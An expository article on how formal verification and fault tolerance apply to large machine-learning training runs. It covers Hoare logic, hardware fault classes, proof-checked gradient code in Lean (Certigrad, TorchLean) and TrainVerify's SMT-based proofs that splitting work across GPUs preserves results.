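# Formal verification and fault tolerance as guarantees for large machine-learning systems

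## What a guarantee has to cover, and the faults it must survive

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Fault tolerance means building a system so that it keeps delivering correct results when some of its parts fail. Both ideas are decades older than the large language models engineers now apply them to. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs that occupy thousands to tens of thousands of GPUs (processors that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once) for weeks or months and cost millions of dollars. At that scale, parts fail often, and a software bug can damage the model without stopping the run.

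Formal verification and fault tolerance developed separately, though John von Neumann contributed to both. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits him and Alan Turing with showing how to prove a program correct, each using a small example. The first electronic computers also had unreliable components, and von Neumann was among those who worked out how to combine enough duplicates of them into circuits that still give correct answers. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace this work forward to 1967, when Avižienis united duplication, error detection and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system. That same year, Robert Floyd published a formal method for proving flowcharts correct, and in 1969 Tony Hoare adapted it to ordinary program text.

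SIFT, an aircraft-control computer that SRI International designed for NASA, was an early project that needed both formal verification and fault tolerance. NASA was studying fuel-saving aircraft that would depend on their computers to stay stable, so the crew could no longer take over from a failed machine. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a design in which several processors run each task and vote on the result, typically two out of three. The team also set out to prove the design correct, because testing could not measure a failure rate as low as the one they needed.

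### One training step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each position the function yields a probability for every token that might come next. Training repeats one short procedure, the training step, a great many times:

1. In the forward pass, the machines run the model on a batch of text.
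2. They compute the loss, a single number that is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that really came next.
3. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
4. The optimizer, a fixed rule, uses the gradient to change every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

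With the simplest optimizer, gradient descent, the whole step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The optimizers in practical use also keep running averages of past gradients, so the state of a run is more than its parameters.

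Each training step starts from the state the previous step produced. Later steps may repair a wrong update or build on it, and the loss is a poor guide to which is happening. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking training runs, points out that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, which may be the wrong ones.

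### Three ways of splitting the step

No single GPU can hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so engineers divide the step across several GPUs in three main ways.

Data parallelism divides the batch among replicas, each a group of machines with a full copy of the model. Each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the text. The replicas then perform an all-reduce, which adds up their gradients and gives every replica the sum. They all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

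Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within a layer. (A model consists of successive layers, and most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication.) Suppose a layer multiplies a row of numbers $x$ by a matrix $W$. Cut $x$ into a left and a right half and $W$ into a top and a bottom half, and

$$xW = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2.$$

One GPU computes $x_1W_1$ and another computes $x_2W_2$, and an all-reduce adds the two products to get the right answer. Each product alone is incomplete, even though it has the correct shape and its entries look plausible.

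Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different machines. Intermediate results travel forward from group to group, and gradients travel back. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces lets the groups work at the same time.

Large runs combine all three. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes replicas of thousands of GPUs each, with a mix of parallelism inside each replica and data parallelism between replicas. Engineers at Meta keep each replica within one data centre because latency between buildings is about 30 times that within a rack.

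### Proof and test

A test runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what the specification requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites Edsger Dijkstra's dictum that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Testers try finitely many inputs for a finite time, so a later run may still fail. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow.

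The classic small example is Hoare's program for dividing $x$ by $y$ using only subtraction, where all variables are nonnegative integers. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) goes through the program line by line.

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. Here the invariant is $x = r + y \cdot q$. It holds before the loop, when $r = x$ and $q = 0$. Each pass subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds one to $q$, and since $(r - y) + y(1 + q) = r + yq$, the invariant still holds. The loop stops only when $r < y$, so this one proof shows that $q$ is then the quotient and $r$ the remainder for every pair of numbers.

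If $y = 0$, however, the loop never stops. The proof is still valid, because Hoare's notation $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q\}$ means only that if the precondition $P$ holds before program $S$ starts, the postcondition $Q$ holds *when $S$ finishes*. Guaranteeing that the program finishes also requires assuming $y \geq 1$ and proving termination. In a 1949 talk, Turing had already described how to prove termination by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops, such as $r$ in this program. A correct proof of a correct-looking statement can therefore leave out a case the user cares about, so the first thing to read in any verified system is the statement of the theorem.

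The same form of guarantee exists for training. Let $f$ be the model as its developers wrote it, for one imaginary device, and let $g$ be the execution plan, the operations of one training step after the split across machines, with the communication included. Lu and colleagues prove that

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every admissible input } x,$$

a property they call parallelization equivalence. Their proof treats the values as exact real numbers, which real GPUs do not have. Tests have a hard time here for reasons beyond Dijkstra's. GPUs round, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, so a split and an unsplit run differ slightly even when both are right. For the largest models there is no unsplit run to compare with, and a smaller test can miss bugs that appear only at full scale.

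### The chain from intention to trained model

Between what people want and the file of parameters they end up with lies a chain of seven links:

1. the intended behaviour of the model;
2. a mathematical specification, meaning formulas for the model, the loss and the optimizer;
3. the model code, which programmers usually write as if for a single device of unlimited power;
4. the execution plan;
5. the compiler and the kernels, which turn each operation of the plan into instructions for a GPU (a kernel is a small program for one such operation);
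6. the hardware;
7. the trained model.

A guarantee about one link does not cover the next. A proof of parallelization equivalence shows that the execution plan computes the same thing as the model code. If the model code contains a wrong formula, the proof still succeeds and the wrong formula runs on ten thousand GPUs. Lu and colleagues state that they do not verify the kernels or communication libraries below the execution plan. McCarthy listed similar gaps for verified programs in general: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler or the proof-checking program may have a bug, and the formal specification may differ from what the customer wanted.

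*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The sample is small, but the proofs worked where they applied. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols they covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, which is the unproved code that connects the proved part to its surroundings.

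### Fetzer's objection

Whether proofs about software can guarantee how it runs on hardware has been the subject of bitter argument. The philosopher James Fetzer maintained in *Program Verification* (1988) that the whole enterprise rests on an equivocation between algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about, and running programs, which are physical processes whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concluded that proof as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

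Fetzer's main target was Hoare, who had written that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. A mathematician later noticed that the quotation then in circulation omitted Hoare's qualifying words "in any given environment". In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues replied that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems and is never conclusive.

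The most useful reply came from the logician Jon Barwise. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he argued that a correctness proof is a theorem about a mathematical model of a computer, and that it applies to the real computer as far as the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and people still rely on it to predict the orbits of planets. He also thought that models of computers fit better than most.

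Barwise seems right about the logic, and on a single machine in 1989 the mismatch between the hardware and the model was small. McCarthy remarked that the world would be much better off if machine error were the usual reason for programs to fail. On a training cluster, the mismatch is routine. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 78% of unexpected interruptions to hardware-related failures, and numerical trouble or silently corrupted data accounted for 5.5% of all interruptions. Fetzer's premise therefore means that a proof about a training run is incomplete without some account of what happens when the hardware departs from the model, but it gives no reason to abandon proof.

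### Five kinds of fault

What the hardware and software can do wrong falls into five classes, and they call for different remedies.

In a crash fault, a component stops and does nothing further. At Meta, a firmware bug put storage drives into read-only mode with critical errors, and automated tools detected and removed the affected servers. The standard remedy is the checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to continue the run from a given step. A more ambitious remedy lets the healthy replicas keep running while the broken one restarts.

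A slow machine produces correct values late. Since all participants must join each all-reduce, one slow GPU delays all the others. Meta's engineers look for the GPU that spends the least time inside the communication operation, because the slow one joins last, while the others are already waiting. The values need no correction, so timing measurements and a replacement are enough to handle this fault.

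A silent error is a software bug that makes results wrong without stopping the run or raising an error message. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a small configuration function determines whether the all-reduce runs in a layer's backward pass. If that function wrongly returns "false", each GPU continues with its partial product instead of the sum. Such bugs are common. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three training frameworks and five models. A proof about the execution plan can rule out the missing all-reduce before the run begins. Engineers check the parts that no proof covers by comparing results with a trusted reference.

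Silent data corruption produces similar symptoms, but its cause is faulty hardware. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers used the parameters' position in the model to identify the server that held them. Proving the program correct would not have prevented this, because the program was not at fault. The remedy is to repeat a computation that should give identical results and look for a machine whose result differs.

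A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including send plausible but different values to different recipients. Wensley and colleagues worked through a case with three clocks, A, B and C, each of which regularly resets itself to the median of the three readings to stay synchronized. Clock A runs slightly ahead of B, and C is faulty. C's degraded signal appears slightly ahead of A when read at A, but slightly behind B when read at B. The median at each good clock is therefore its own reading, so neither adjusts and the two drift apart. Preventing this requires an algorithm that works even under the faulty part's worst behaviour, however unrealistically malicious it may seem. The SIFT team allowed themselves to ignore a behaviour only if they could prove it sufficiently improbable.

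Whether a wrong value comes from software or hardware affects whether repeating the computation will catch it. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same calculation to separate computers (the word then meant people), and added that the check is stronger if they use different methods. Machines that repeat a training computation normally run the same code, and so use the same method. A vote among three of them can overrule one faulty chip, but if the code lacks a necessary all-reduce, all three will agree on a wrong result.

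### Four things "guaranteed" can mean

Someone who calls a training system guaranteed may be making any of four claims:

- The update rule is right: the code for one step computes the loss, gradient and parameter change that the specification defines.
- The machines carry it out: after splitting, compiling and rounding, the hardware produces that update to within a known error.
- The run survives faults: crashes and corrupted values neither end it nor spoil its result.
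- The trained model does what people want.

None of these implies another. A checkpoint system can restore a run perfectly after every crash while the run trains on wrongly formatted conversations, a problem that Wen and colleagues check for separately because it raises no error. A correct update rule, executed without error, can still produce a model that nobody wanted. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a service as failing if it does not comply with its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

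McCarthy's example was a program that clears airplanes to land. Proving that it issues the right clearances for the requests it receives is a mathematical problem about the program, but proving that the airplanes land safely also requires a theory of the sensors, the radios and whether pilots obey. For a language model, the difficulty starts before any proof, since no one has fully specified the intended behaviour.

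Surviving faults can conflict with carrying out the update rule. When Meta's fault-tolerant system loses a replica, the others continue without it, so the step uses less data than planned. A replica that rejoins contributes a gradient of zero for one step while it catches up. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 GPUs, extrapolated to the full cluster, and found more variance during training but no significant harm to the final model's quality. The run still reaches different parameters than an undisturbed run would have, so every such recovery would violate a specification that required those exact parameters.

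## Proving that the training code computes the right update

Training code with a wrong gradient usually still runs. The loss may fall too slowly or stop falling, but noisy data or a poor choice of model can have the same effect. Selsam, Liang and Dill point out in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) that engineers tend to blame those causes first, so coding errors can go unnoticed indefinitely. Their example is Theano, a machine-learning library that was then almost ten years old. A user had reported a model whose loss kept diverging partway through training. The developers ran experiments and compared Theano with other systems before they agreed that Theano was probably at fault, and they still had not found the cause.

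Selsam and colleagues propose writing the learning program in a proof assistant. People use this software to write programs, theorems and proofs, and it checks every step of each proof. The developer writes the program, states as a theorem what it should compute, and tries to prove the theorem. If the program has a bug, the theorem is false and the developer gets stuck trying to prove it, usually close to the mistake.

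### A proof that gets stuck

Softplus is the function $\log(1+e^x)$, which turns any number into a positive one. Suppose a programmer needs its derivative and writes $1/(1+e^x)$. In Lean, the proof assistant that Selsam and colleagues used, the program and the claim look roughly like this:

```
def softplus     (x : ℝ) : ℝ := log (1 + exp x)
def softplusGrad (x : ℝ) : ℝ := 1 / (1 + exp x)

theorem correct : ∀ x, softplusGrad x = ∇ softplus x
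```

The last line is the specification: for every real number $x$, the program returns the derivative of softplus. To prove it, the programmer types tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal with a simpler one. A couple of them unfold the definitions. Another applies the rules of calculus to the right-hand side, where the derivative of $\log u$ is $u'/u$ and the derivative of $1+e^x$ is $e^x$. This leaves

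$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}.$$

No tactic can finish the proof, because the equation is false. But its right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the programmer can copy it into the program and rerun the same proof, which then succeeds.

A test could easily have missed the mistake. Both formulas give 0.5 at $x=0$, a natural first value to try, but they differ everywhere else. At $x=1$, the wrong formula gives 0.27 and the right one gives 0.73. Both formulas are positive everywhere, so training with the wrong one might still push many parameters in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. A tester who tried $x=1$ would also have caught the bug, but the proof doesn't depend on anyone choosing that value.

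### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system that computes gradients for models that make random choices as they run. Their test case was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of random numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. The loss of such a model is an average over all possible random draws, which a program usually cannot compute exactly. Certigrad makes one draw and computes a gradient from that. Its main theorem is that this sampled gradient equals the true gradient on average:

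$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big].$$

Here $g$ is the model's data-flow graph, which describes the computation as operations linked by the arrays of numbers passed between them. $X$ stands for the values that one random run produces, $\mathrm{cost}$ for the loss of that run, and $\mathrm{bprop}$ for Certigrad's gradient program. A single sampled gradient may be far from the true one, but on average the error is zero.

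The theorem requires that the graph is well formed, that certain operations are differentiable for every random draw, that the integrals defining the averages exist, and that the derivative can be moved inside those integrals. The team's first version had none of these conditions, and they added them one by one as they found that the proof needed them. They then wrote a program that proves the conditions for particular models, and ran it on their autoencoder.

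The team also used the proof to write the code. They started with a placeholder that always returned zero, and when the proof got stuck, they added the code it required. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results instead of recomputing them, and tried to prove it equivalent to the slow one. The new code was short and simple, but it had two errors, which they found when the proof failed.

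To see whether the result was usable, Selsam and colleagues trained the autoencoder in both Certigrad and Google's TensorFlow on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both ran on two CPU cores. The loss fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass over the data. The proofs add no running time because Lean checks them once, during development. Certigrad's theorems cover gradients and graph rewriting, but not Adam, the optimizer used in this test.

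Certigrad was nearly as fast as TensorFlow because most of the running time went into multiplying matrices, which it did with Eigen, an optimized but unverified library. The theorem therefore applies only if Eigen's operations match their definitions in Lean. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas the program used floating-point numbers, which are rounded.

The team also assumed the standard facts of calculus as axioms instead of deriving them, which is riskier than it sounds. Take the harmless-looking axiom that $x/x=1$ for all $x$, without the condition $x\neq 0$. Then

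$$0 = 0\cdot 1 = 0\cdot\frac{0}{0} = \frac{0\cdot 0}{0} = \frac{0}{0} = 1,$$

and from $0=1$ anything follows, including the correctness of a program full of bugs. The team knowingly used careless axioms of this kind in their first draft and repaired them later. The repair added preconditions to the theorem but changed nothing in the program, and they concluded in hindsight that they had removed every bug well before the proof was trustworthy. Most of the practical benefit seems to have come from attempting the proof. Finishing it was what entitled them to say that no bugs were left.

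### Shapes and graphs in TorchLean

TorchLean, a Lean library that became public in May 2026, applies the idea to a much wider range of models (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). Programmers define and train networks in it much as they would in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. They use the same definition of a model to run it and to prove things about it.

In TorchLean, the shape of an array is part of its type, so a program that feeds seven outputs into a layer expecting eight inputs will not compile. Ordinary frameworks detect such mismatches only when the program runs, and they can miss some because they automatically stretch a small array to fit a larger one. If a framework stretches a list of corrections along the wrong axis, the result has a plausible shape but the wrong values. TorchLean requires the programmer to write any stretching explicitly.

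Shape errors are among the most common bugs in machine-learning code, so this check is worth having, but a program can pass it and still be badly wrong. For example, leaving out an all-reduce doesn't change any shapes.

TorchLean also gives every supported model one mathematical meaning. The library translates the model into a data-flow graph $G$, and each operation in the graph has a definition in Lean. Evaluating the operations in order defines a function, written $[\![G]\!]$, and the theorems are about that function. More commonly, people export a trained model from PyTorch into another file format and analyse the copy. If the exporter changes the padding of an image, for example, the analysis may be valid for the copy but not for the model people run.

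TorchLean, too, still has to translate the programmer's code into the graph. George and colleagues prove that this translation preserves meaning, but only for the forward pass of a restricted class of programs. They leave arbitrary programs to future work.

### The theorem on reverse-mode differentiation

Training software computes gradients in the backward pass by reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Each operation has a local rule that takes the rate at which the loss changes with the operation's output and gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The software applies these rules backward through the graph, from the loss to the parameters, and adds up the contributions wherever the model used a value more than once.

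For $L = x\cdot\mathrm{softplus}(x)$ at $x=1$, the backward pass starts from 1, the derivative of $L$ with respect to itself. The multiplication rule sends $\mathrm{softplus}(1)=1.313$ back to $x$ and 1 back to softplus. The softplus rule multiplies that 1 by softplus's derivative, 0.731, and sends the result back to $x$. The correct gradient is the sum of these two contributions, $1.313+0.731=2.044$. A program that kept only the latest contribution would give a wrong answer even though both local rules were right, so a proof has to cover how the program adds up contributions as well as the rules.

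The theorem that George and colleagues prove is

$$\mathrm{backprop}(G,x,v) = \big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\top} v.$$

The Jacobian $D[\![G]\!](x)$ is a table of the rates at which each output of the graph changes with each input, and $\top$ swaps its rows and columns. The backward pass starts from the vector $v$. When the graph's only output is the loss and $v=1$, the right-hand side is the gradient of the loss.

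The proof rests on a property that can be checked one operation at a time. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of a single operation and $\delta$ a small change to its input. Then

$$\langle J\delta,\; v\rangle = \langle \delta,\; J^{\top}v\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Pushing a change forward and comparing it with $v$ gives the same number as pulling $v$ back and comparing it with the change. If this holds for a graph, and for one more operation attached to its end, it holds for the extended graph, and so by induction for a graph of any size. A further step connects the property to the ordinary definition of a derivative.

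The graph proof therefore needs to be done only once, and a developer who adds an operation has to prove only that operation's rule. PyTorch and JAX, Google's framework, use the same combination of local rules and a backward walk. According to TorchLean's *Autograd Proofs*, confidence in their implementations comes from tests, numerical checks and years of maintenance.

The theorem has hypotheses that matter in practice:

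- Every operation's local rule must be correct, which takes a separate theorem for each operation.
- The inputs must avoid points where no derivative exists. A common building block called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no derivative at exactly zero. Logarithms need positive inputs, and a maximum must have no ties. Software has to return something at these points and follows a fixed convention, which the calculus theorem does not justify.
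- The graph must be finite and fixed in advance, so a loop whose length depends on the data has to be unrolled first.
- Arithmetic must be exact.

George and colleagues list proofs for matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and the basic form of attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different positions in a text. They do not claim the theorem for complete GPT models or for the masked blocks that make them up, where the mask prevents each position from using later tokens. Work on individual operations has since advanced. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, nearly every operation in the library's main table now has a proved gradient. In its softplus example, a single tactic now proves the derivative. If the formula is wrong, the tactic stops and displays the equations it could not prove, much as in 2017.

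A correct update requires more than a correct gradient. TorchLean includes a proof that its plain gradient-descent step computes $\theta-\eta\nabla L$. Programmers can also train with Adam and similar optimizers, but its guide describes momentum, Adam's running averages and gradient clipping as extensions that still need proofs.

### Numbers and GPU kernels

TorchLean makes the user choose what kind of number a model uses. The gradient theorem uses exact real numbers. George and colleagues also defined standard 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean for running models, including infinities and the special values that represent invalid results, and proved how its basic operations round. They explicitly assume that a particular chip follows this definition. Running a model this way is far slower than running it in PyTorch. One stage of a small experiment with a neural controller took about 1,212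 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are much faster, but when the paper appeared they were opaque, so a proof could not refer to their values. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), these numbers have had a mathematical model since August 2026, and the developers compared it with real machine arithmetic on a standard set of test cases.

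The same release fixed several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Such bugs can let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Some could be exploited only by a malicious program running inside Lean, but others could also make a separate rechecking tool accept an invalid proof. A developer is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but the kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to guarantee its theorem.

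For serious training runs, TorchLean calls GPU code outside Lean that nobody has proved correct. Its developers instead write down exactly what they assume about that code. Among other things, TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* lists the assumption that five basic operations, including addition and square root, return the same bits on the GPU as in the Lean definition. If they do, the proved error bounds also apply to the GPU's results. Tests compare the two, but passing them does not prove the assumption.

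In the current version, the backward walk is Lean code, but on a GPU, PyTorch's C++ library, LibTorch, computes both the array values and the local gradients. The gradient theorem needs every local rule to be correct. On a GPU it therefore holds only if LibTorch is correct, so an auditor knows to examine that library.

### How large the models are

The models that people have trained in TorchLean are small. TorchLean's *Model Zoo Deep Dive* describes the model produced by its `gpt2` command as a small one with similar components to OpenAI's GPT-2 but otherwise unrelated to it. The longest GPU run among the validation checks in TorchLean (2026) trained a simple feed-forward network for 50,000 steps, while the GPT-style model ran for 100 steps. The trained networks whose behaviour George and colleagues analysed are also small, and include a one-layer classifier for 8-by-8-pixel digits.

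Another Lean project, Koonce's *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (2026), goes further. It contains proofs of the whole-network gradient for five image-recognition networks and adds no axioms of its own. The Lean code writes out the entire training step, including the optimizer, as one graph, which a conventional compiler turns into GPU instructions. For each network, Koonce ties the parameter updates in the graph to a proved descent step. The proofs do not cover the compiler, the rounding or the code that prints each operation as text, so these must be trusted.

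Koonce trained these networks on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of more than a million photographs, using four consumer graphics cards. One network, ConvNeXt-T, reached 82.15% accuracy, and the networks covered in the accompanying book all came within 0.2 percentage points of reference versions in JAX. So gradients proved correct can be used in ordinary training and give competitive results. But Meta's two-trillion-parameter model is roughly 70,000 times as large as ConvNeXt-T, which has about 29 million parameters.

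### Why a frontier run gets no guarantee from this

The main obstacle to verifying the largest training runs is that their software is not written in a proof assistant. Developers use PyTorch, JAX or their own frameworks, with GPU kernels tuned for speed, and rewriting all of that in Lean would be a huge project even before anyone proved the kernels correct. Model size matters less, because the theorem on reverse-mode differentiation holds for a graph of any size.

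TorchLean offers a shortcut for existing PyTorch and JAX models. A programmer adds one line to the model, and TorchLean captures the data-flow graph and checks its structure and types. PyTorch or JAX then runs the computation as before, with its own differentiation. The documentation states that these checks do not prove that the captured graph matches the Python program. A lab that used the shortcut would therefore get a good shape checker but no added assurance that its gradients are correct. TorchLean's developers also list several things for which they have no proofs, including training on more than one GPU and mixed precision, the common practice of using lower-precision numbers for most of the arithmetic and higher-precision ones where accuracy matters.

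Suppose someone did all this work anyway. Correct gradients would still not guarantee that training converges. Let the loss be $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose gradient is $\theta$ and whose minimum is at zero. With a learning rate of 3, gradient descent gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 3\theta_t = -2\theta_t,$$

so the parameter doubles in size at every step and runs off to infinity. Every gradient along the way is exact.

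The code can also compute the wrong loss. If a bug in the mask lets a language model see the next token during training, the model can learn to copy that token, and the loss falls nearly to zero. The gradient theorem still holds, because the backward pass correctly computes the gradient of a useless objective. George and colleagues use leaks of this kind to argue that the formal definition of attention should include the mask. Including it makes the bug possible to catch, provided someone also states and proves that no output depends on later tokens.

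A model trained with the right loss, in a run that converges, may still perform poorly outside its training data. One of Koonce's demonstrations is a plant-leaf classifier, trained through the same pipeline as the networks with proved gradients. It scored 99.57% on photographs from the laboratory and 17.80% on those from the field.

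## Proving that splitting the work across machines does not change the result

The Lean proofs cover a program on a single machine. A large run has to split that program across machines, and engineers can get the split wrong even when every gradient rule is right. Suppose a layer multiplies the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4). The correct product is $1\cdot 3+2\cdot 4=11$. With tensor parallelism, one GPU computes 3 and another computes 8, and an all-reduce has to add the two numbers. If the program leaves out the all-reduce, the first GPU continues with 3 and the second with 8. The program doesn't crash, because the next layer can take either number as input.

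An all-reduce can also include the wrong GPUs. Suppose two more GPUs form a second replica, which processes the row (5, 6) and computes the products 15 and 24. Each replica should add only its own two products, giving 11 for the first and 39 for the second. If the code specifies the wrong group, all four GPUs join a single all-reduce and continue with 50.

Lu and colleagues searched the commit logs and GitHub issues of three training frameworks (NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed and nnScaler) for bugs caused by splitting the work.

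| Cause | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | nnScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly split operation or array | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong communication | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Wrong order of operations | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All bugs | 26 | 28 | 25 |

Some bugs have more than one cause, so the counts by cause add up to more than the totals. The table contains only bugs that somebody noticed.

Lu and colleagues describe a scaling bug in Megatron-LM that took users, developers and volunteers ten days to reproduce and trace. It appeared with context parallelism, which divides a long text among $c$ GPUs. The code multiplied the loss by $c$ because a later step would divide the gradient by a number that included $c$. But if a user chose to average the loss per token, that later step divided by the number of tokens instead, so the gradients came out $c$ times too large. In the year before the fix, people had filed more than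 five issues about the same few lines of code, and some had misdiagnosed the problem.

### What the proof has to show

Parallelization equivalence, as defined earlier, means that the execution plan $g$ gives the same result as the unsplit model $f$ for every input. To prove it, Lu and colleagues use a more detailed definition that follows each array through the computation. Let $t$ be an array in the data-flow graph of the unsplit model, and let $M(t)$ be the set of its pieces in the execution plan. The plan is equivalent if, for every such array and every input $x$,

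$$t(x)=\bigoplus_{t_i\in M(t)} t_i(x).$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for how the pieces fit together. Usually they join end to end, add up to the whole, or are identical copies of it. In the example, the pieces of the row (1, 2) join end to end, and the products 3 and 8 add up to 11. After the all-reduce, both GPUs must hold a copy of 11. Without the all-reduce, they hold 3 and 8, so the equation fails for that array.

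Both graphs describe a complete training step, including the backward pass, the optimizer's update and reported quantities such as the overall size of the gradient. Equality for one step therefore extends to the next, and so to the whole run, if both runs start from the same state and receive the same batches, and the plan does not change.

### How TrainVerify builds the proof

Lu and colleagues built TrainVerify on top of nnScaler, a framework that takes a model written for one GPU and divides it among many. nnScaler produces an execution plan as a graph and generates the distributed code from the plan. TrainVerify compares this graph with a second plan, which nnScaler produces for a single GPU. PyTorch's tracing records only the forward pass, so TrainVerify reconstructs the backward pass from PyTorch's differentiation rules and adds the optimizer and the reported quantities.

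TrainVerify then replaces the numbers in both graphs with unknowns. The row becomes $(x_1,x_2)$ and the column $(w_1,w_2)$. In the unsplit graph the product is $x_1w_1+x_2w_2$. Let $r$ be the expression that the first GPU ends up with in the split graph. TrainVerify gives an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula can be satisfied, the formula

$$x_1w_1+x_2w_2\neq r.$$

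If the plan contains the all-reduce, $r$ is the same sum and no real numbers satisfy the formula, so the two graphs agree for every input. Without the all-reduce, $r=x_1w_1$, and the solver can satisfy the formula with $x_2=w_2=1$, which the developer gets as a counterexample. TrainVerify uses Z3, a solver from Microsoft, but first tries to simplify the two expressions until they match, which is much faster when it works.

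To write such formulas, TrainVerify needs a record, called the lineage, of which pieces belong to which array and how they fit together. For each piece, the lineage gives the slice of the original array it covers and whether its values are complete or must still be added to those of other pieces. nnScaler had this information while dividing a model but then discarded it, so the team changed nnScaler to keep it. They also matched arrays that had different identifiers in the two graphs, using the lines of source code that had produced them.

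A formula for a whole language model would be far too large. Z3 can give up or run out of memory even when comparing a single entry of one array. TrainVerify therefore uses the lineage to cut both graphs into matching stages, and proves for each stage that if the inputs correspond, so do the outputs. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are consecutive stages of the unsplit model and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their counterparts in the plan, then

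$$f_1=g_1\ \text{ and }\ f_2=g_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f_2(f_1(x))=g_2(g_1(x)).$$

TrainVerify verifies many stages in parallel. The proof of each later stage assumes that the earlier stages are correct, so the whole proof holds only if every stage passes. This isn't circular, because data moves through the graph in one direction and each stage depends only on the inputs and earlier stages. For a plan with eight GPUs, running the stages in parallel cut the total verification time from over 90 seconds to under 18.

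### Why small arrays can stand for large ones

A single stage can still contain millions of unknowns, so TrainVerify shrinks the arrays before it calls the solver. A dimension with thousands of entries may keep only a few. The solver's proof then covers only the smaller model, so Lu and colleagues also need a theorem that extends the result to the full size.

The theorem relies on how regular the operations are. In a matrix product, every entry of the result comes from the same formula, applied to different inputs:

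$$c_{1,1}=a_{1,1}b_{1,1}+a_{1,2}b_{2,1},\qquad c_{2,2}=a_{2,1}b_{1,2}+a_{2,2}b_{2,2}.$$

Such an operation consists of a formula $\theta$ and a map $\tau$, which gives the input positions that the formula reads for each output position $i$:

$$y[i]=\theta\big(x[\tau(i)]\big).$$

In a language model's operations, moving one place along the output normally shifts the positions the formula reads by a fixed amount. In one dimension, a formula that reads one value for output position $i$ reads it from position $\tau(i)=mi+b$. Two points determine a line, so if the split and unsplit versions agree for all inputs at output positions 0 and 1, they have the same $m$ and $b$ and agree everywhere. With more dimensions, the solver has to check every position whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

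A separate argument covers sums over a whole array. If two ways of combining numbers give the same result for any two numbers, and neither depends on order or grouping, then by induction they give the same result for any longer list.

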